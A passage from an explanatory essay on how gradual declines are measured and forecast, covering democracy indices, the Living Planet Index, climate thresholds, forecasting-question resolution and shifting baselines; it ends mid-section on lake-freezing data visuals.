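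Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' beliefs with how much each expert's V-Dem ratings had changed between 2012 and 2023. An expert's opinion of the trend in their own country predicted these changes better than their opinion of the global trend did. They conclude that global pessimism plays a minor role at most, shifting ratings by about 3 per cent of the scale.

However, the decline under dispute is just as small. The ratings that enter V-Dem's liberal democracy index, each on a scale from 0 to 1, changed by −0.03 on average. In the same data, the most optimistic view of the world is associated with a change 0.09 higher than the most pessimistic view. On a scale from 0 (most pessimistic) to 1 (most optimistic), the experts' average view was 0.18, and a neutral view would be 0.5. If the whole correlation were bias, neutral experts would have recorded a change 0.09 × (0.5 −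 0.18), or about 0.03, higher, which would cancel the average decline. It probably isn't all bias, since what experts see at home also shapes their view of the world. But these results can't exclude a bias large enough to matter.

### What the counts leave out

Observable indicators also involve judgment, though less visibly. Someone has to decide how to classify independent candidates, or which round of an election to use. Knutsen and colleagues cite an elections dataset that supplied several of Little and Meng's indicators. Two coders working on the same cases agreed 83 per cent of the time on average, but only 58 per cent on the question with the least agreement.

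Even perfect agreement between coders doesn't make an indicator valid. Knutsen and colleagues imagine a rule that counts a country as democratic if its official name includes "democratic". Everyone who applied the rule would get the same answer, but they would count North Korea as a democracy.

Some of the scores in Little and Meng's index are almost as odd. China has a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the 12 indicators were available for China, and the term limits in its constitution were enough for full marks until Xi Jinping removed them in 2018. Turkey's best year is 1980, when the army seized power. Little and Meng reply that they built the index to summarise global trends, and warn against using it to rate single countries. That is a fair reply to errors that cancel out across countries. Gaps in the data are a more serious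 problem. Countries that lack data tend to be the ones where V-Dem records a decline, so a global average that leaves them out will look too stable.

The counts may also cover the wrong parts of democracy. Freedom House, an American organisation that has rated countries since the 1970s, reports 17 consecutive years of decline up to 2022. Its research director Yana Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, explains that its ratings of elections have barely changed since 2005. Freedom House and its critics therefore roughly agree about elections. The decline it reports came from civil liberties, above all freedom of expression.

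Gorokhovskaia also shows that counts of journalists killed or imprisoned can be badly misleading. Murders may stop because the press has become free or because there is nobody left to silence. In Russia, 31 journalists were killed before 2010 and six afterwards, yet independent Russian media now exist only abroad. In Nicaragua, two journalists have been murdered since 1993 and two were in prison when Gorokhovskaia wrote, but the government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets in 2021 and has seized newspapers' ink and paper.

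Little and Meng still want to know why leaders who have weakened people's rights aren't staying in power longer. One answer they suggest themselves is that voters punish leaders who try to weaken rights. In that case, attacks on democracy would be real, but election results would stay flat. Gorokhovskaia mentions Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro lost the presidency in 2022 but violence followed.

### Predicting the ratings from the facts

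In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues (2024) combined the two kinds of evidence. They trained a machine-learning model to predict expert-based democracy scores from 26 observable features, such as vote shares, suffrage and changes of government. They trained it only on years before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding. The model then predicted scores for 167 countries after 2000 from those features alone. If experts had kept the same standards and the features still indicated the same level of democracy, the predictions should match the actual scores.

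| Index (rescaled from 0 to 1) | Fall in actual global average | Fall in predicted global average |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0.037, from 2012 to 2022 | 0.011, from 2017 to 2022 |
| Freedom House | 0.060, from 2005 to 2022 | 0.011, from 2017 to 2022 |

The facts alone imply a decline that begins later than V-Dem's and is less than a third as large. This decline is within the predictions' margin of error, and Weitzel and colleagues suggest that "stasis" describes the world better than "backsliding". The gap between the predictions and Freedom House's scores is much wider. Weitzel and colleagues suspect this is because Freedom House reworded several questions and expanded its team of analysts from 14 to 23 around its 2006 edition, just as its scores began to fall.

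When Weitzel and colleagues trained the model on earlier periods of democratic growth, it correctly predicted the declines between the world wars and in the 1970s. But it learned from data before 2000 which election results usually go with a free press. If rulers have since found ways to silence the press without changing those results, the model will overrate their countries. Its ratings would also be higher than the experts' if the experts had merely become stricter. Weitzel and colleagues measure the gap between facts and ratings more carefully than Little and Meng did, but their method doesn't explain it.

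More facts about civil liberties would help to show whether experts have lowered their ratings because of a real but subtle decline or because their standards have changed. Little and Meng propose asking experts for concrete information, such as the share of the media that the state owns, and collecting worldwide data on attacks on the courts. Researchers could also count newspaper closures in every country since 2000. If closures have risen where experts have lowered their ratings, that would support a real decline, while a flat count would support a change in standards. The rise in jailed journalists is a small piece of evidence for a real decline, although more thorough reporting might account for some of it.

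### Weights, and whether strengths offset weaknesses

V-Dem's comparison with 1978 describes the average citizen, so it weights each country by population, a choice that doesn't involve expert judgement. India has 17.7 per cent of the world's people. If its score fell by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the weighted average would fall by 0.035, while a simple average of 179 countries would fall by 0.001. *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* (Nuttall, 2026) quotes a passage from V-Dem's report saying that country averages in Eastern Europe have declined only marginally over the past decade, while the average citizen's level of democracy has fallen. Even Little and Meng's index of observable facts drops noticeably from about 2018 when they weight it by population, though mostly because of India and China.

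Either weighting can be right, depending on the question. A population-weighted average suits a question about how people live, while a simple average suits a question about how often democratic institutions fail. Problems arise when someone mistakes the answer to one question for the answer to the other.

A composite index, which combines several indicators into one number, also needs a rule for whether strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. Suppose a country scores 0.9 for its elections and 0.1 for its press freedom. Averaging the scores gives 0.5, which looks like a middling democracy, while multiplying them gives 0.09, which looks like a dictatorship. Averaging makes sense if a good electoral system partly compensates for a censored press, and multiplying does if both parts are necessary because elections are worth little when voters can't learn what the government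 has done.

V-Dem measures electoral democracy by averaging an additive and a multiplicative index, which would give about 0.3 in this two-part example. Freedom House adds up 25 indicators worth four points each. A country that loses all its media freedom therefore loses at most four points out of 100 on that indicator, however much the rest of its democracy depends on a free press. The choice of rule also affects the trend. If the press score falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while elections stay at 0.9, the average drops by 9 per cent but the product halves.

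### The Living Planet Index

Ecologists have had a similar argument about the Living Planet Index, which summarises trends in thousands of vertebrate populations since 1970. *Random population fluctuations bias the Living Planet Index* (Buschke, Hagan and colleagues, 2021) explains that the index describes the average trend in populations, not the loss in the number of animals. Newspapers have often misreported it as the share of the world's wildlife that has disappeared, with figures of around 70 per cent.

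The index uses a geometric mean. To find the geometric mean of 100 numbers, one multiplies them together and takes the hundredth root. Suppose that one of 100 populations falls by 99 per cent, to 0.01 of its original size, while the other 99 hold steady at 1. The geometric mean is then

0.01^(1/100) ≈ 0.955

so the index falls by 4.5 per cent. The ordinary average of the same 100 numbers falls by only 1 per cent. If three populations collapse in this way, the geometric mean falls by 13 per cent, although 97 per cent of populations haven't changed at all.

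The geometric mean treats a halving and a doubling as equal and opposite, which is reasonable for measuring growth rates but misleading for counting animals. If one population of 1,000 animals shrinks by half and another of the same size grows by half, there are still 2,000 animals, but the geometric mean falls by 13 per cent.

Leung, Hargreaves and colleagues (2020), in *Clustered versus catastrophic global vertebrate declines*, showed that fewer than 3 per cent of the populations in the real index accounted for its estimated average decline of more than 50 per cent since 1970. Without those populations, the global trend became an increase. Murali, Caetano and colleagues (2022), in *Emphasizing declining populations in the Living Planet Report*, were among those who disputed this analysis. Leung and colleagues had removed the steepest declines but kept the steepest increases. When the steepest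 increases are also removed, the index again shows an overall decline.

Both calculations are correct, so the middle of the distribution can't support a confident claim in either direction. Leung and Hargreaves, in *All is not lost for biodiversity*, still found widespread decline in 17.5 per cent of the vertebrate groups they studied, and strong declines in about 15 per cent of populations even within groups that were largely stable. These figures are more useful to conservationists than a single average because they indicate where the losses are.

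Later critics questioned the calculation itself. Buschke and colleagues found that random fluctuations make the index fall even when populations are stable overall. *The Living Planet Index is not a reliable measure of population changes*, a summary of a more recent critique, describes several other problems that bias the index towards decline and calls the claim of a 70 per cent fall unsubstantiated. McRae, Marconi and colleagues, at the Zoological Society of London, have defended the index as a transparent way to represent the available data while they look for improvements. Nobody in this dispute denies that many species are in serious trouble. But a forecaster who predicted "a 50 per cent decline in wildlife" in 1970 could have been right or wrong depending on which average the judges used.

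### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also lose its validity because people know about it. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments try to use them for control.

Knutsen and colleagues give an example from election fraud detection. People who invent vote totals tend to favour certain digits, so researchers can look for suspicious patterns in official results. But once they have published the method, officials can fake results with random digits. The test would then find less and less fraud, however much there was. Such an outdated indicator is worse than a noisy one because its errors make the situation seem to be improving.

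Term limits are similarly easy to adopt for show. Knutsen and colleagues note that Recep Tayyip Erdoğan introduced them in Turkey while centralising power, and any index that rewards term limits would have counted their introduction as progress.

Ecologists have proposed the Living Planet Index as an indicator for international biodiversity policy, but it could create perverse incentives too. The index counts only proportional changes, so a hundredfold increase in one population exactly offsets a 99 per cent fall in another. A government could let a fish population drop from a million to 10,000, breed a colony of frogs from 10 to 1,000, and report no change, although it would have 989,010 fewer animals.

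Experts can learn to recognise new tricks, so it is worth keeping them involved even if their standards may drift. The safest observable indicators are those that are hard to fake. A ruler can hold elections, permit a few tame opposition parties and write term limits into the constitution without giving up any power, but can't fake an election defeat without leaving office.

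## How can a forecasting question about a gradual change be made to resolve?

A forecast that a country's democracy index will "fall below 0.5" could be right if it means for a single year and wrong if it means permanently. Question writers check for such ambiguity with the clairvoyance test, also called the clarity test, which the decision analyst Ronald Howard discussed in *Decision Analysis* (1988). They imagine someone who knows the whole future, including every newspaper and instrument reading. A question passes if this clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it means.

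Howard later added that the clairvoyant has no judgment. The clairvoyant could count the northern cod perfectly but couldn't say whether the stock had "collapsed" by 1980. The question "Will there be less than 500,000 tons of cod aged three or more on 1 January 1980?" passes the test because answering it takes only knowledge.

When a question fails the test, it is hard to show that a forecaster was wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note in *Forecasting Tournaments* that forecasters who appear to be wrong can claim that the event almost happened or will happen eventually. Both claims are easy to make about a gradual change, since an index that stands at 0.51 really has almost fallen below 0.5.

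### Forecasts that nobody could check

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Muehlhauser (2019) tried to learn how accurate forecasts of ten years or more had been. The review's main finding was that little could be learned from past forecasts, partly because so many were too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

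Some precise forecasts were also hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older in 2000. The researchers who checked this found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older. For a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, they found figures for other years but not for 2000. Both questions were clear enough for a clairvoyant to answer, but the researchers had to do some guessing. A data series may also end. In June 2026 EU Reporter carried a warning that funding decisions threaten the observations that climate assessments depend on.

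Muehlhauser also describes an easy mistake to make with slowly changing quantities. A 1978 forecast predicted that 55.2 per cent of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in work in 1990, and the true figure was 58.5 per cent. The researchers judged the forecast wrong because they had read it as a prediction of when employment would first reach that level, which was about 1985. Predicting that a quantity will be at a certain level in 1990 is different from predicting that it will first reach that level in 1990, and a forecasting question should specify which is meant.

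### One series, three dates

An invented index shows how much the wording matters. Its threshold is 0.5, and its yearly values are:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The rule "first year below 0.5" resolves the question in year 3. "Five-year mean below 0.5" resolves it in year 6, because the mean is 0.51 for years 1 to 5 and 0.492 for years 2 to 6. "Three years running below 0.5" resolves it in year 7. A forecaster who gave an 80 per cent probability to a fall below 0.5 by the end of year 5 would get a Brier score of 0.04 under the first rule and 0.64 under either of the others.

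The first rule is the fastest but also the easiest to trigger by accident. Suppose an index isn't declining but stays around 0.53, with independent yearly noise that has a standard deviation of 0.02. It has a 6.7 per cent chance of falling below 0.5 in any one year, and about a 50 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten years. Its chance of meeting either of the slower rules in those ten years is under 0.3 per cent. Requiring a duration or an average therefore protects well against false alarms, but delays resolution by three or four years in the example above.

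The threshold matters as much as the rule. If it were 0.47 instead of 0.5, a "first year below" question would resolve in year 7 rather than year 3. Researchers who study the Atlantic circulation also have to choose a threshold, because the circulation can weaken a lot without stopping.

Publishers also revise their data. If the index's publisher raised the year 3 value from 0.49 to 0.50, the first year below the threshold would become year 5, and the other two dates would stay the same. If the publisher instead lowered the year 4 value from 0.51 to 0.49, "three years running" would resolve in year 5 rather than year 7. The five-year mean resolves in year 6 in either case, because the first revision moves it by only 0.002 and the second by only 0.004. Question writers can avoid disputes by naming the release that counts, such as the first one published after the end of the year.

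If the index recovers to 0.53 in year 8, all three questions will still have resolved "yes". Someone who fears a permanent loss might prefer to ask whether the index will fall below 0.5 and stay there for ten years, but would then have to wait ten more years for the answer. The question should also name who will rule on cases its author didn't foresee.

### The 1.5°C limit

Climate scientists have had to make these choices for the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments pledged to try to keep global warming to 1.5°C. The limit refers to an average over decades, but as the University of Leeds' *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming* explains, there is no formally agreed way to define the current level of warming.

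The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a 20-year average temperature and dates the crossing of a warming threshold to the middle of the 20 years. This smooths out natural swings such as El Niño, which warms the planet for a year or so, but it also means nobody can confirm a crossing from observations until ten years after it happens. In *Approaching 1.5°C*, Betts, Belcher and colleagues compared the dates that this rule and several others would have given for the crossing of 1.0°C.

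| Rule | Year of crossing 1.0°C | When the answer is available |
|---|---|---|
| 20-year average, dated to its midpoint | 2011 | 2021 |
| 10-year average, dated to its midpoint | 2012 | 2017 |
| Smoothed curve through the observations | 2012 | At once |
| End of a 30-year trend line | 2013 or 2016, depending on the dataset | At once |
| 10 years of observations joined to 10 years of forecasts | 2011 or 2014, depending on the forecast | At once |

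Betts and colleagues recommend the last of these, which keeps the IPCC's 20-year average but fills in the missing decade with model forecasts. For 2022 it gave about 1.26°C, while the average of the previous 20 years was 1.03°C. In a University of Exeter statement, Betts argued that waiting for the full record would create "a decade of otherwise preventable delay".

The disadvantage is that half of the average is a forecast. Cannon (2025), in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach*, warns that the date will be biased if the models leave out something that affects the climate, and mentions the 2020 limits on shipping pollution as a possible example. A forecaster who disagreed with the models about the next decade could also lose a bet on the current level of warming before anyone knew who was right.

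Other researchers treat hot years as an early sign. According to *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds*, once three individual years have been above 1.5°C, human-induced warming is at least 90 per cent likely to have reached that level, under current policies. A single such year could come up to 12 years before it does. The first was 2024. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the EU's Copernicus climate service called it virtually certain that 2026 would be the second.

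Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler, in *A year above 1.5 °C*, conclude that the world has most probably entered the first 20-year period that will average 1.5°C of warming. Eos' *We're About to Reach the Paris Agreement Limit* reports their probability as over 99 per cent and Cannon's as 76 per cent. Cannon assessed whether the long-term average has already crossed the limit, whereas Bevacqua and colleagues assessed whether the 20-year period has begun, and its midpoint comes ten years after its start. Their probability also depends on future emissions. It would fall to about 50 per cent if emission cuts slowed warming to a fifth of its recent rate.

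By December 2026, the world had passed 1.5°C for a single calendar year and for the three-year average of 2023 to 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2026). It had not passed it for a 20-year average. Two studies from 2026 put the long-term crossing in 2028 and 2029, as ten Brinke (2026) reports in *Global warming less than 1.5°C is already a thing of the past*. If the crossing comes in 2029, observations will confirm it in 2039 under the IPCC's rule.

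The choice of dataset can shift these dates too. Copernicus put warming in 2025 at 1.47°C, according to Scientific American. IGCC (2026), an international team that updates the main climate indicators every year, put it at 1.39°C in a brief for policymakers. Forster (2026) reports in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* that human-induced warming is rising by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, the 0.08°C gap between the two estimates amounts to about three years of warming.

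The possibility of recovery also matters for questions about warming. The World Meteorological Organization expects the world to overshoot 1.5°C, at least temporarily (*2025 set to be second or third warmest year on record*). If temperatures later fell back below that level, "Will warming exceed 1.5°C?" would resolve "yes", but "Will warming be above 1.5°C in 2100?" might resolve "no".

### Ice-free seas and collapsed ecosystems

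Scientists call the Arctic Ocean "ice-free" when it has less than a million square kilometres of ice, an area about the size of Egypt. They chose this threshold because thick ice along the northern coasts of Greenland and Canada is likely to last long after the rest has melted. Waiting for that ice to melt too would delay the question's resolution and add little information about the Arctic.

Forecasts that use the same level have still differed in what they measure and over what period. In its 2013 report, the IPCC called the Arctic nearly ice-free once the September ice *extent* had stayed below a million square kilometres for at least five consecutive years. Its 2021 report used the average ice *area* in September, and predicted that this would fall below a million at least once before 2050. Extent is the larger measure because it counts the whole of any grid cell that is at least 15 per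 cent ice. A cell of 625 square kilometres with 20 per cent ice adds 625 to the extent but only 125 to the area. The averaging period also matters. In a 2024 review, Alexandra Jahn and colleagues expected the first ice-free day about four years, and possibly ten, before the first ice-free month.

Ecosystems are harder, because no single quantity suits all of them. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps a Red List of Ecosystems, on which an ecosystem has collapsed when it has lost its defining features everywhere and no longer sustains its characteristic native species. Assessors turn this into numbers by choosing a suitable variable for each ecosystem and the value at which it would count as collapsed. They then calculate how far the ecosystem has moved towards that value:

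relative severity = (starting value − current value) / (starting value − collapse value)

If a marsh's yearly inflow of water has dropped from 100 units to 40 over the past 50 years, the severity of the decline depends on the inflow at which the marsh would collapse. If it would collapse only at zero, the severity is 60/100, or 60 per cent. If it would collapse at 30 units, the severity is 60/70, or 86 per cent. When the whole marsh is affected, a severity of at least 50 per cent makes it Endangered and at least 80 per cent makes it Critically Endangered, so this marsh would be Endangered in the first case and Critically Endangered in the second. Assessors who are unsure of the collapse value can use a range of values and report a range of categories, but a forecasting question about the marsh's category might then have no single answer.

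### Forecasting the quantity itself

A forecaster can avoid choosing a threshold by giving probabilities for every value that the quantity might take. With a single threshold, the choice of threshold can determine which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster expects the invented index to be 0.50 in year 7, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and another expects 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The actual value is 0.46. On the question "Will it be below 0.5?", the first forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 and the second's is 0.004, where lower is better. On "Will it be below 0.45?", the first scores 0.002 and the second 0.025.

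The continuous ranked probability score removes this dependence on the threshold by adding up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds:

score = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − *o*(*x*))² d*x*

where *F*(*x*) is the forecast probability that the value will be *x* or lower, and *o*(*x*) is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't. The first forecaster scores 0.026 and the second 0.007, so the second made the better forecast overall.

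Climate forecasters already publish ranges. For each year from 2026 to 2030, WMO predicts a global temperature between 1.3°C and 1.9°C above the 1850–1900 average. Samaa TV's *Global temperatures may stay near record highs through 2030* cites the same report's estimates of a 91 per cent chance that at least one of those years will exceed 1.5°C and a 75 per cent chance that the five-year average will. Anyone with the full distribution could calculate the probability for a different threshold. But such a forecast still needs a reliable data source, and people have to decide which values would be catastrophic.

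### Bundles of questions and panels of judges

Some fears don't correspond to any one quantity. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Policymakers want to know whether China will become more aggressive, but only smaller questions, such as whether its navy will clash with Japan's, resolve cleanly. Tetlock proposes asking a cluster of small questions that each give a little evidence about the big one. Ideally, people on both sides of a debate would choose the questions and say in advance how much each answer would change their minds.

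At the same event, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that a country might do several of these things for unrelated reasons, without becoming more aggressive overall. Tetlock agreed, but said the events would still tip the debate one way or the other. How much they should change the odds that the pessimistic view is right depends on how closely the events are related. If five events are each twice as likely under that view, and are otherwise independent, seeing all five multiplies the odds by 32. If one border incident caused all five, seeing them multiplies the odds by only 2.

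Another option is to ask the vague question and appoint people to answer it later. Muehlhauser's example is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether two companies would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named judges would decide, and if they disagreed, three named physicists would vote. Muehlhauser warns that such arrangements can be prohibitively expensive and that judges may be unable or unwilling to rule when the time comes, which is a serious drawback for a question about 2060.

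A panel also changes what people are forecasting, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with a survey of AI experts in 2025. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would then pick each one as the closest match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. The institute's report first presented this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that the share of a panel is not a probability, and that an expert who doubts the panel's judgment should give a different answer to each question. Someone who expects 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20 per cent if it isn't, should combine a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress with these figures as follows:

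0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

The institute corrected its wording, but at least one respondent had misread the question, and nobody knows how many others did. The institute had a good reason to involve the panel, because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would make a direct forecast impossible to score. Asking for a direct forecast as well as asking about the panel would have shown what the experts believed and still produced something to score.

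### A dispute over a suit

Disputes can break out even when everyone has seen the evidence. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket took bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. In late June he came to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on Polymarket's disputed questions, and they decided the answer was "no". By then, people had traded more than $200 million on the question. Losing bettors complained that token holders could have a financial stake in the result.

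People disagreed about what the word meant, so more photographs of the clothes wouldn't have helped. The rules called for a consensus of credible reporting, which works well for an election result but badly for a borderline case, where no consensus may exist. People could likewise disagree about what "collapsed" means in the question "Has democracy in this country collapsed?"

### Does a precise question miss the point?

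Critics of forecasting tournaments compare them to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a lamp-post because the light is better there. Tetlock takes the comparison seriously, and the way researchers build question sets supports it. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) note in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that earlier automated sets relied on regularly published data such as weather and share prices, which limited their usefulness. *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of information discovery, discards any question for which there is no reliable date of first occurrence. This rule is a sensible way to avoid disputes, but it excludes most gradual catastrophes, so a good record on the remaining questions is weak evidence of skill at forecasting such catastrophes.

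A precise question can also produce a false negative or a false positive. A country's index might stay at 0.51 after its elections have stopped mattering, or drop to 0.49 in a bad year and recover. These possible errors are a good reason to use more than one question, but they don't justify going back to vague ones, because a vague forecast can be just as wrong without anybody being able to tell.

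How much a threshold misrepresents a harm depends on how the harm grows. "1.5 C is not a cliff edge," the climate scientist Samantha Burgess told Insurance Journal, adding that every fraction of a degree matters. Warming of 1.49°C and of 1.51°C would do nearly the same damage, yet a yes/no question with a threshold of 1.5°C would resolve differently for each. For harm of this kind, a forecast of the quantity is more informative. A threshold is worth using despite this distortion when crossing it changes something, such as when a party loses the majority it needs to block constitutional amendments, or when a fish stock falls to the level at which the law requires a fishing ban.

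## What if the baseline moves along with the decline?

A law that closes a fishery when the stock falls to half its normal size works only if the normal size stays fixed. The normal size is a baseline, the past state against which people measure change. If officials recalculate it from recent surveys, it will fall along with the stock, and the fishery may never close. Researchers call this moving reference point a shifting baseline.

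Judgments of a slow decline can drift even when every survey figure is correct. The reference period drifts if people compare this year's cod with the last few years instead of the early 1960s. Standards drift if judges become stricter or more lenient, for example if they now rate a stock "fair" that they would once have rated "poor". The concept drifts if the same words come to mean something else, for example if officials start counting crabs towards a "healthy cod fishery".

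### A baseline that trails by five years

Suppose a quantity starts at 100 and falls by 1 per cent a year. Its loss against a fixed baseline keeps growing. Against a baseline that trails by five years, the loss is the same in every year from the fifth onwards:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9 per cent

| Year | Quantity | Loss since year 0 | Loss over the last five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
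| 25 | 77.8 | 22.2% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 60.5 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 36.6 | 63.4% | 4.9% |

Someone who predicted in year 0 that the quantity would fall "more than 20 per cent below normal" would be right from year 23 on if the judges used the fixed baseline. If they used the trailing one, the prediction would never come true, even when almost nothing was left.

The trailing comparison measures how fast the quantity is falling, not how far it has fallen. If the decline slowed to 0.5 per cent a year after year 50, the quantity would drop from 60.5 to 59.0 over the next five years, but the measured loss would shrink from 4.9 to 2.5 per cent. Officials could truthfully report that the measured loss had halved. If the quantity then stopped falling, the measured loss would fall to zero within five years, even if the quantity never recovered.

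### What fishers remember

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly argued that fisheries scientists were making a similar mistake over whole careers. Each generation took the stocks it found at the start of its working life as normal and measured later losses from there, so each new generation started from a lower baseline. Pauly called this "shifting baseline syndrome". If a stock shrank by 1 per cent a year, a scientist who had worked for 40 years would have seen a third of it disappear, and a colleague with ten years' experience only a tenth. If everyone worked for 40 years, and equal numbers were at each stage of their careers, the average loss they had seen would stay at about 18 per cent however long the decline went on.

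Researchers later looked for this pattern in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had fallen steeply over 60 years. They surveyed 108 fishers from three generations. The old fishers named five times as many depleted species and four times as many depleted fishing sites as the young ones did. A gap like this would appear even if everyone's memories were accurate, since young fishers can't have watched a species disappear before they were born. But the gap still shows that the old fishers' knowledge hadn't reached the young.

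Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, reviewed 73 studies from 30 countries, most about farmers and fishers. The studies contained 77 measures of how people perceived their environment, and 64 pointed clearly one way or the other. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64. The pattern was strongest for depleted resources such as fish (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of 31).

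These counts ignore the size of each effect, so a tiny difference in a small sample counts as much as a large difference in a big one. All the studies compared people of different ages at a single time rather than following a population over the years, so the generations might differ for other reasons while the population's baseline stays the same. Older people may also remember the past as better than it was. Soga and Gaston doubt that this had much effect, because nearly all the studies come from places where the environment really has deteriorated, but people can exaggerate a real decline.

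Professionals may be less susceptible to shifting baselines. Researchers interviewed 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England and found that experience had no significant effect on what interviewees considered the current, maximum or target numbers of six species. A larger sample might have revealed an effect, but it would have been too small to matter much in practice. This may be because professionals have good records and can look up bird counts from the 1970s instead of relying on memory.

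### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

Baselines can also move well within one person's lifetime. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues used Twitter to measure how fast in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate* (2019). They collected 2.18 billion posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and counted how many in each county and week mentioned the weather, because people tend to comment on weather that surprises them. They compared each week's temperature with the county's average for that time of year in 1981–1990, and also checked how unusual the same week had been in each of the previous 15 years.

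In cold conditions, an unusually cold week prompted more posts than a normal one, except in counties that had had such cold for more than five years in a row. How remarkable people found the weather depended mainly on the weather two to eight years earlier. People in hot and humid places seemed to get used to unusual heat even faster, although those estimates were less precise.

Moore and colleagues then applied this moving baseline to projections of American temperatures up to 2100 under a high-emissions scenario. The warming is very large relative to the 1981–2010 average, but relative to the moving baseline, temperatures are only slightly above normal throughout the century and 26 per cent of years seem cooler than expected. The 1.5°C limit avoids this problem because it is measured from 1850–1900, whichever averaging rule is used.

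The posts cover less than three years, so the five-year figure comes from comparing counties with different weather histories, not from observing people as they adjusted. The projection also assumes that people will get used to heat as they did to cold, where the data were better. People who post less about the heat may still believe in climate change. Moore and colleagues add that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to than average temperatures.

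### When a problem becomes rare

A drifting baseline can also exaggerate a problem. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. For some of the students, that share then fell in steps to 6 per cent. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students for whom the share stayed at half didn't change their answers.

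The drift persisted when Levari and colleagues warned people that blue dots would become rarer or told them to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people weakened it but didn't stop it. Harder judgments drifted too. As threatening faces became rare, people began to see neutral faces as threatening, and as unethical research proposals became rare, they began to reject ambiguous ones. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that two experiments reproduced the colour result, and that changing the mix of colours changed how similar they looked. That may be why telling people to be consistent doesn't help much.

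Suppose an inspectorate handles 200 serious violations and 200 borderline cases a year. It reports all the serious violations and a tenth of the borderline cases, 220 in total. Later only 60 serious violations occur a year, but the inspectors now report 70 per cent of the borderline cases, which brings their total to 200. Reports have fallen by only 9 per cent, although serious violations have fallen by 70 per cent.

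On a single scale such as colour, widening a concept and lowering the standard for applying it are the same thing. The two differ when a word comes to cover a new kind of thing. Levari and colleagues give the example of "aggression", which a 1960 dictionary defined as "an unprovoked attack or invasion". Today the concept can include asking people where they are from.

When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead of rarer, people called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue. So a worsening problem may seem milder than it is, just as a shrinking one may seem as bad as ever. Critics suspect that democracy experts have grown more pessimistic. If the effect applies to these experts, it would have made them stricter only if abuses had been getting rarer.

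The effect found in the original experiment may not apply to people who judge slow declines. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 51 people who judged dots both with and without being told after each answer whether it was right. As blue dots became rare, people without feedback called more of the ambiguous dots blue, as in the original experiment. With feedback, they called fewer of them blue. People who judge slow declines seldom learn whether they were right, so the condition without feedback resembles their situation more closely. But feedback replaced one drift with its opposite, a tendency to overlook rare things, which also affects people who search X-ray images of luggage for weapons. Giving feedback also required a boundary between blue and purple, which the experimenters drew arbitrarily.

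What people already believe about a category may also matter. Albrecht and Spektor's *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites research that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

### Lakes that freeze or don't

Some indicators may be easier to notice than a slowly moving average. Princeton, New Jersey, has had no dramatic floods or wildfires, but its residents used to skate on Lake Carnegie, which no longer freezes reliably. Grace Liu, then a student at Princeton University, found a sense of loss about this among long-term residents and in old newspapers. This finding led to the experiments in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), which involved 799 people.

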